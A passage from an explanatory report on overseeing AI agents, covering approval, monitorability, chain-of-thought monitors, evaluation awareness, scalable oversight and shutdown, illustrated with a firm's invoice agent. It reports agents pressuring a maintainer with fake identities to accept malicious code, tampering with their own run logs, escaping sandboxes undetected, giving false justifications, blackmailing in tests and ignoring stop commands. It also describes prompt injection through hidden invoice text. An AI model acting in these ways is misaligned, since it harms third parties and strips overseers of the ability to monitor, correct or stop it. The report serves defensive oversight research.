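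People may learn to oversee agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They also argue that the comparison is weak, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while a long plan is still running. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that people can improve. Halfway through their experiment, they showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants didn't check more often, but more of their checks were aimed at something that could really go wrong. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain. If feedback explains the rest, a firm could help its clerks catch more bad payments by telling them which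 ones they missed.

### Whether a person improves the result

A fallible overseer may still be worth having if the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and reading.

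Both reviews express results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*(average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation*

so that a positive number means the combination did better.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Results analysed | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

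AI helps people, but on average a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two would alone. The last figure for 2026 rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and the researchers audited only small samples of their agents' work. However, the same pattern appears in two largely separate bodies of research.

The 2024 review found that the benefit of combining a person with an AI depends on which of them is better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = +0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people managed 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people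 who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

Some newer results are more encouraging. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who worked with a language model on stock decisions did about 10% better than the better of the two working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people answering questions with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions the model could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. Results in medicine are closer to the average. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, the latest from 2026, none of which found that physicians with AI clearly outperformed the AI alone.

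As agents improve, more overseers will be in the position of the people judging hotel reviews. That is a serious problem for approval as a general method, but average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it limits losses from rare, costly mistakes. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 payments, of which 20 are bad, and a manager stops ten of the bad ones but also 29 good ones. This raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 39, so accuracy falls from 98% to about 96%. But if each bad payment loses £5,000 and each wrongly stopped one costs £50 in phone calls, the manager has saved £50,000 at a cost of £1,450.

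Taken together, the reviews are a good reason not to have people redo an agent's ordinary decisions. The 2026 review also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this exploratory comparison doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

### Oversight as a licence for flawed systems

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which restrict fully automated decisions or require human discretion. According to Sterz and colleagues, he objected that there is a lack of evidence that people can provide this oversight, and that it may serve mainly to legitimise flawed systems.

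The promise of human oversight can lead a firm to buy a flawed agent. The furniture maker's board learns that an agent sometimes pays forged invoices and is about to reject it, but agrees to the purchase when the vendor points out that a clerk must approve every payment. If the clerk misses most forgeries, the firm is less safe than it would have been with no overseer, because the board would then have rejected the agent. Green's complaint is about how the system got permission to operate, which makes it different from the complaint that approvers serve as scapegoats after a failure.

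Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them to do so. Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but find the research more mixed, since operators in some studies did identify a machine's errors. They also note that laws such as the EU AI Act require *effective* oversight. That requirement meets Green's objection only if somebody measures how effective the oversight is. For example, a firm can fairly count its clerks as a safeguard if it has tested them on forged invoices and found that they catch nine in ten, but not if it has merely appointed them.

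### Remedies, tested and untested

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies in six groups. Some are for developers, who design what a reviewer sees, and others for the organisations that use agents. The furniture maker might adopt them as follows:

| Remedy | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The manager decides whether to pay before seeing the agent's recommendation |
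| Fewer and better-prepared decisions | Software checks the account numbers first, and related payments arrive in one batch |
| Measuring the overseer | The firm plants known forgeries and records whether the manager stops them |
| Training and practice | Clerks process some invoices each month without the agent |
| Workload | Clerks take breaks and rotate between supervising and other work |
| Role design | Whoever approves payments has no target for paying quickly |

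Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures, because breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when the overseer's judgement is failing. The list draws on earlier research into automation and human-computer interaction, though a few items are new proposals. They want researchers to evaluate the measures with agents.

Researchers have tested related ideas, mostly on medical advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases, three of them with deliberate errors in the model's advice. One group also saw the model's overall accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most promising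 result for a firm with an invoice agent, although the method works only when the other models detect the first one's errors.

The form of an explanation also affects people's accuracy. In an experiment with 101 radiologists (*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*), step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

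A test with an actual agent was less successful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's usual record of its steps. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence is a drawback because people are already confident when they miss defects.

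Sterz and colleagues describe two further methods supported by some evidence. The first makes people think about a case before they decide, which partly counters their tendency to follow the machine's answer, though users like such systems less. In the second, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The machine proceeds alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, this method made the joint decisions of people and machines more accurate.

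Planted errors are worth trying in any firm that relies on approval, because they supply the evidence that Green asks for. If the furniture maker adds 20 harmless forgeries to a quarter's payments and the manager stops 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%. With only 20 forgeries, the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%, so the firm would need several quarters of results for a more precise estimate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also surveillance, which an employer might use against staff. Clerks may also learn to recognise the firm's own forgeries better than a criminal's.

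### A narrow escape in July 2026

A human reviewer stopped an agent in an alarming incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI was testing how well agents could solve a cyber security challenge. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

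In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

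The maintainer was well placed by the standards of Sterz and colleagues, with the power to reject the code and the knowledge to judge it, but was an outsider with no part in the test. AISI, the agents' operator, had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then shut down all the runs within an hour.

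AISI calls the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases, because stopping the agent depended on human vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have held. A persistent agent can also try again, and this one considered adopting a new identity after people publicly challenged it. If each reviewer independently has a 90% chance of rejecting malicious code, the chance that ten reviewers all reject it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

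## Can anyone see what an agent is doing?

AISI's test agents misbehaved for three days before an alert reached its staff. Even attentive overseers can act only on the information they receive. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A manager needs monitorability to judge a payment before approving it, and a firm that relies on fixed limits needs it to find out when one has failed.

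### One disputed payment

Suppose the oak supplier phones three weeks after delivering the panels to ask for its £48,000. The agent's list of invoices says "matched and paid". The finance manager can look for an explanation in several places:

| Where the manager looks | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects, such as the bank statement | The money went to an account the firm had never paid before | Whether the agent, a clerk or a thief sent it |
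| Tool calls | The agent opened the invoice, the order and the warehouse record, then sent the payment. It never opened the supplier's file | Why it used the new account |
| The full log, which adds times, credentials and all the text the model received | The invoice contained a line in white type announcing a new account | Whether that line caused the payment |
| The chain of thought, the reasoning the model wrote before it acted | "The supplier has changed banks, so I will use the new account" | Whether this was the real reason |
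| Internal activity, the numbers the model computes as it works | Perhaps signs that the model treated the hidden line as an order | What most of the numbers mean |

The manager can block the account based on the bank statement alone, but needs to know the cause to decide whether the agent can keep working. If the agent followed instructions hidden in an invoice, any invoice could hijack it again, but if it confused two suppliers with similar names, correcting the records might be enough.

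The manager can get the first three kinds of evidence from the bank and the firm's own software, but the others are harder to obtain. Developers of closed models often show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, and nobody can examine internal activity without access to the model itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) predicted that even with access, researchers would need further breakthroughs before they could reliably oversee agents this way.

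A log is useful only if the agent can't change it. According to ifeng's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, OpenAI's agents have tried to alter the records of their own runs. The agents' reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in tampering with that reasoning. The furniture maker can reduce the risk of altered logs by having the harness write them to storage that the agent has no permission to edit.

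### A complete record and a legible one

A record is complete if it contains everything that happened, and legible if a person can use it to understand why it happened. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats auditability and legibility as separate principles. If the invoice agent makes ten tool calls for each of 300 payments, its log gains 3,000 entries in an afternoon. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each entry would need more than eight hours to read them.

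Serious incidents can go unnoticed even when an agent's actions are fully recorded. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August, when staff were assembling records for METR.

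Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but evidence of the fourth incident had existed for about seven months before anyone recognised it.

Summaries make a record easier to read by leaving things out, and they may leave out the fact that matters. A better display would keep the full log but show, beside each payment, whether the account number came from the invoice or the supplier's file, which would have exposed the oak payment.

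### Why the agent's summary is weak evidence

An agent's summary comes from the same process as its mistakes. If hidden text has led the agent to accept a false claim that a supplier changed banks, the agent will probably report the change as fact in its summary, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

A calculation shows how little such a summary can add. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, and the agent writes "supplier details checked" beside 99% of good payments and 95% of bad ones. Among payments with that note, the share of bad ones is

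*(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00096*

or about one in 1,040. The manager has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the manager phones the supplier on the number already on file, and that this call confirms 99% of good payments but only 2% of bad ones. The share of bad payments among those confirmed falls to about one in 50,000. These figures are invented, but they show why the source of the information matters. The note looks nearly the same whether a payment is good or bad, while the phone call usually gives a different answer.

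The manager therefore needs evidence from a source other than the agent, such as the bank statement, the warehouse record or a conversation with the supplier. A second AI's summary helps less if that AI has read only the agent's summary.

### What a chain of thought can reveal

Like a summary, the chain of thought is the agent's own writing, but developers have often treated it as more informative. They ordinarily train reasoning models by rewarding the final result, without grading the reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues argue that the reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

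A model's written reasoning may be informative for two reasons. The first is that a model sometimes has to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. The results of later layers can return to earlier ones only through what the model has written. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it.

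Models have sometimes described their misbehaviour plainly. Korbak and colleagues quote one that wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". If the invoice agent wrote something similar, a monitor could hold the payment before it reached the bank, even though the tool calls alone might look normal.

But copying an account number from an invoice takes very little reasoning, so the agent doesn't need to write anything about it, and the manager would be relying only on its habit of doing so. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, particularly once people trust agents with high-stakes work. A harmless chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the agent's actions are safe, though a worrying one is still a good reason to investigate.

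*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides the failures of this kind of monitoring into three types. The agent may never mention the changed account, it may mention the change in a form that nobody can follow, or it may state the change clearly and the monitor may still draw the wrong conclusion. Changing the monitor can't fix the first problem, because the information isn't there. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring the first two separately, as *coverage* (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and *legibility* (whether a person can follow it).

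### When the written reason is not the real one

A clear, detailed explanation can still be wrong about what drove a decision. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated versions of the original test, run after AISI's security incident in July 2026. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

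Someone who read only the chain of thought might conclude that Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about its surroundings. Its answers to direct questions cast doubt on that explanation, but they don't establish the real cause, since a model's answers may not reflect how it reasons during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

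The manager can guard against this by comparing the agent's stated reasons with the log. If the agent wrote that the supplier had confirmed its new account, the log should contain an email or a call from the supplier. If it doesn't, the explanation is false, whatever the agent's real reason was.

Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers reward reasoning that looks good, it may reveal less about how the model makes decisions. Even if developers reward only results, long training might make the text drift from readable English. Some experimental designs let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers instead of readable text.

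### Monitorability in 2026

By late 2026, several developers were reporting that their newer models were harder to monitor. Wang, Low and colleagues studied two indirect measures of monitorability at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026): how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training, and some with altered designs, did better without written reasoning. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

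AISI used mathematics problems to test whether models can reason without writing down their working. ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and the result may not carry over to tasks such as invoice fraud, but it weakens the argument that models must write down their reasoning on hard tasks. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

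The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training a model to be monitorable made its chain of thought more useful, whether or not its monitorability had declined. Nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training. Korbak and colleagues had already urged developers to publish monitorability scores and consider them before releasing a model. A developer could then, for example, go back to an earlier version if a later one became too hard to read. Going back would mean giving up some capability, which is a lot to ask of a company under competitive pressure.

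### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that a model may state this recognition in its output or chain of thought, or show it only in its internal activity.

It has become very common for AI models to consider that they might be in an evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

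This makes testing less useful for its main purpose, which is to predict what an agent will do in use. Suppose the furniture maker tests its agent on forged invoices from a made-up company called Sample Supplies. If the agent suspects a test and checks those invoices with unusual care, its success doesn't show how it will treat a forgery during normal work.

The size of the problem depends on how much the agent's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. An operator normally needs 598 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 0.5% or higher with 95% confidence. In the worst case, runs in which the agent suspects a test provide no evidence about real use. If the agent suspects a test in 96% of runs, that leaves only about 24 informative runs, and the operator can rule out only failure rates of about 12% or higher. If the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, all 598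 runs count.

We can't tell from the 96% figure which case is closer to the truth, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. Anthropic's own audits provide better evidence. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much awareness of a test shaped what the model did. A score of 6 means the awareness influenced a real choice. By cheema's account, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic still doesn't estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse.

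A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better to make a good impression, but it may also behave worse. Mythos 5 apparently used the idea of a simulation to excuse an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they had recognised the test.

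Firms can rely less on tests if they also monitor real work. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also recommends keeping chains of thought readable, because researchers have learned much of what they know about models that deliberately underperform in tests from reading them.

### AI systems as monitors

Most firms don't have enough people to read every log, so they increasingly use AI monitors. A monitor is usually a language model that reads an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). For the oak payment, the monitor might detect that the agent had never opened the supplier's file, and hold the money until the manager had checked the payment.

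Even after a firm has accepted the cost of false alarms, it still needs to know what its monitor misses. When AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating in tests, it compared the monitor's results with examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and treated the number of cases detected as a minimum. The same comparison allows a rough correction:

*estimated total = real cases found ÷ share of known cases the monitor catches*

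If the furniture maker's monitor finds 12 bad payments and catches 60% of known ones, that suggests there were about 20 in total. This estimate is probably too low, because people had already found the known cases, so those were likely easier to spot than the rest.

AISI also tested how well a monitor that read agents' actions but not their reasoning could detect them escaping a simulated sandbox. ifeng reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The sandbox was the weakest one tested, and the developer's safeguards were off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long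 reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in its effectiveness will reverse by itself.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents that staff use internally at AI developers. They want independent evaluators to test six claims about this monitoring, including that it covers every place where agents work, that it would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. A furniture maker could ask its vendor similar questions.

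### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

A monitor may also be less capable than the agent it checks. *Scalable oversight* means trying to supervise AI systems reliably when their abilities may exceed the evaluator's. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one approach, called debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. If one system argues for making the oak payment and another argues against it, the second has a reason to point out the changed account, and the manager only has to check that fact. Debate works less well if one side can make an argument so complicated that neither the judge nor the opponent can find the flaw.

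Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They treated it as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and rated both with Elo scores, which chess players use to compare strength. A player's expected score against an opponent who is *d* points stronger is

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))*

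so a player 400 points behind can expect about 9% of the points. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at oversight, however. In the model that Engels and colleagues used, skill at a given task stays flat while a system is too weak to do the task at all, then rises with general ability, and levels off once the system has mastered it.

After testing this model on a version of the simple game Nim, they applied it to four games. In Mafia, players try to identify a hidden culprit. In Debate, systems argue before a judge. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and Wargames is a simulated conflict. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chances of successful oversight were:

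| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but each added step is another chance to fail. In an invented example, an overseer has a 30% chance of success across the whole gap, 60% across half of it, and 75% across a quarter. Oversight in two steps then succeeds 36% of the time (0.6²) and in four steps 32% (0.75⁴), so two steps work best.

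The games are much simpler than supervising a working agent, and the models of 2025 are out of date, so the percentages are not forecasts. The large difference between Debate and the other games is more informative, because it suggests that the design of the task matters a great deal and that a firm should look for checks much easier than the work itself, such as phoning a supplier.

Nested oversight also needs a trustworthy first overseer, because an AI monitor's approval can't establish that an agent is aligned unless someone has established that the monitor is aligned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight system.

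### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An operator can't check most of this alone, so it relies on what developers disclose about their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether its models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. Anthropic judged the risk low, based partly on tests of the models' behaviour and its internal monitoring. It listed as a limitation that the models' awareness of being tested might be more widespread than it believed. The assessment also includes a review by Claude.

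METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. METR saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication.

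Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

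METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself, because reassurance based on models' limited ability will not hold as models improve, whereas good monitoring might continue to work. The review also shows why outsiders need access to more than the public report, since someone who read only that report would have overestimated the monitoring.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

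Both companies let outsiders look more closely that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees. The team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). METR's terms at Anthropic differ from those at OpenAI:

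| Assessors | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Their findings. Anthropic can't veto these, but can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, at OpenAI | What the scope agreed with each of them covers | Their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

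Redactions can leave readers with little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

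Readers therefore know that important evidence exists but can't judge whether METR interpreted it well. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's review is still much better than an assessment by the company alone, because an independent group has seen the evidence and can report how much of it was redacted.

Access is not enough without suitable expertise and repeatable methods, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes. She added that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effects of its harness. This particularly limits what an evaluation can do for the furniture maker, because METR won't discover that the firm's own harness fails to record where an account number came from, even if it finds that a developer's monitoring is weak.

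## Can an agent be corrected or stopped?

Suppose the finance manager has traced the missing £48,000 to a line of hidden text in an invoice. The agent is still running and has 60 more invoices to process. The manager can change its behaviour in several ways, which differ in how soon they take effect and how much they change.

### From redirecting to retraining

| Change | Rough time | Who can make it | What it leaves unchanged |
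|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent mid-task | Seconds | Whoever is working with it | Steps it has already taken, and how it handles the next task |
| Edit or refuse an action | Seconds to minutes | The approver | Whatever led the agent to propose the action |
| Revoke permissions | Minutes | The operator, or an outside service such as the bank | What the agent tries to do, and what its other tools allow |
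| Change its standing instructions | Minutes to hours | The operator or the platform | The model, which may misread or ignore them |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | The developer, or a firm that runs an open-weight model | Past actions, and often some of the unwanted behaviour |
| Shut the agent down | Seconds to minutes | The operator, the platform or the cloud provider | Completed actions, and anything running elsewhere |

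Shutdown comes last because it changes the most, although it is also one of the fastest options.

The manager might redirect the agent by telling it to set aside every invoice with a changed account number. The rest of the work can continue, but redirection relies on the model acting on the message. A hijacked agent may not do so, and Summer Yue's agent kept deleting emails after she had told it to stop.

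Editing an action is more reliable because the software carries out the manager's version. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes software from the company LangChain that lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call. Correcting the forged account number would fix this payment, but some agents keep notes from one session to the next. If this one has noted that the oak supplier changed banks, it may propose the forged account again next month. The companion report therefore recommends that developers save checkpoints of an agent's memory so that people can restore an earlier version.

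Revoking the agent's access to the bank works whatever the model does next, though the agent could still email suppliers and promise them money.

Standing instructions are the text the model receives at the start of every task. An instruction never to pay a changed account would apply to all later payments, including those the manager never sees. It would also delay payments to suppliers who really have moved banks, so the firm should test it on old invoices first.

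Retraining can change tendencies that no instruction mentions, but it may reduce a problem without eliminating it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which better training data cut a model's blackmail rate in a test from 65% to 19%.

The manager can combine these changes. Revoking bank access takes a minute, and correcting the agent's memory and instructions might take an afternoon. The manager can also report the weakness to the vendor, although a better model may be months away.

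### Stops outside the agent's reasoning

Under Principle 8 of the companion report, interruptibility means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so.

A typed "stop" fails this test because the model has to process it like any other text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a more reliable stop is possible because even a model that resists shutdown can only produce text, which has no effect unless a program carries it out. That program is conventional software, so an engineer can revoke its credentials or cut its connection regardless of what the model writes.

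Controls for correcting or stopping an agent work only if the agent can't alter or disable them. According to the companion report, Singapore's IMDA recommends running an agent's kill switch on a separate system that the agent can't alter. Huawei forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the "back" key or the function that ends a program.

A stop mechanism also has to verify who is using it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on a stranger's orders. The stranger had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

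Stopping everything is often an overreaction. In the earlier example of a filter, only one flag in 57 was a real problem, so a firm that shut its agent down at every flag would do so 56 times for nothing. The companion report recommends graded containment, in which the response depends on how serious the anomaly is. For the invoice agent, the steps might be:

1. Slow the agent to one payment every ten minutes.
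2. Pause it while the manager looks at the log.
3. Isolate it from the bank and from email, but let it keep matching invoices.
4. End its process and revoke all its credentials.

The milder steps have few drawbacks, so the manager can take them on weak evidence. They also give the manager time to find out whether the stronger steps are necessary.

Stopping an agent abruptly can cause damage. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, which operators shut down in a fixed order because a sudden halt may release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. If the furniture maker kills its agent in the middle of a payment run, some suppliers will have been paid and others won't, and the firm's records may not show which. It would be safer to block new payments, wait for the bank to confirm those in progress, cancel scheduled tasks and save the log before ending the process.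 The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it doesn't define the term.

### What keeps running

A typical agent runs on equipment and software from several companies, and a stop in one place may leave the rest working. Perez identifies six places to intervene:

| Where someone intervenes | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
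|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The connections to tools and services | Operator | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Operator or cloud provider | The same program, if it starts again on another server |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program, with tool calls already under way |
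| The processors beneath the model | Chip maker or regulator | Work on chips that the operator already has, since export controls cover only their purchase |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects outside the machines, while the log may be damaged |

Perez had two AI models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while for harms such as deepfakes and fraud, mostly nobody had clear legal authority. The 80% probably overstates how often stops are missing, because a database of harms leaves out cases where a system was stopped before it caused any.

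Agents can also start other agents. Suppose the invoice agent may start three sub-agents, one for each group of suppliers, and each of those may start three more. If the manager ends only the first agent, up to 12 others (3 + 9) keep working. With two more levels of sub-agents, up to 120 could keep working.

The companion report describes how Anthropic's framework for managed agents limits the depth of delegation and the number of agents running at once. It leaves to future work the question of how to end sub-agents and background tasks when a firm retires an agent. One solution is to adapt the proposals Perez discusses for processors that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. The furniture maker could make each sub-agent's credentials expire after 15 minutes unless the main agent is still running with the firm's permission.

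An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to stop a large group of agents. By Perez's account, about 1,200 agents in an internal test were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut it off before anyone knew who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents. Someone could also have intervened at the shared store.

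### Where rollback fails

Rollback means restoring things to how they were before the agent acted. The companion report assigns responsibility for this to whoever controls the agent's working environment. It also describes a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into bundles that people can reverse as a unit.

Rollback is easiest inside the firm's own systems. If the agent has changed a supplier's bank details, the manager can change them back. But restoring yesterday's copy of the whole database would also erase the 40 invoices clerks entered today, so the firm needs a record of each change the agent made.

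Once money has left the bank, the firm can recover it only if other people cooperate and the money is still in the account that received it. If the forger has already moved £40,000 of the £48,000, a successful recall returns only £8,000.

Nobody can undo a message that someone has read. If the agent sends a customer's confidential design to a rival furniture maker, the firm can apologise and ask the rival to delete it, but the rival will already have seen it.

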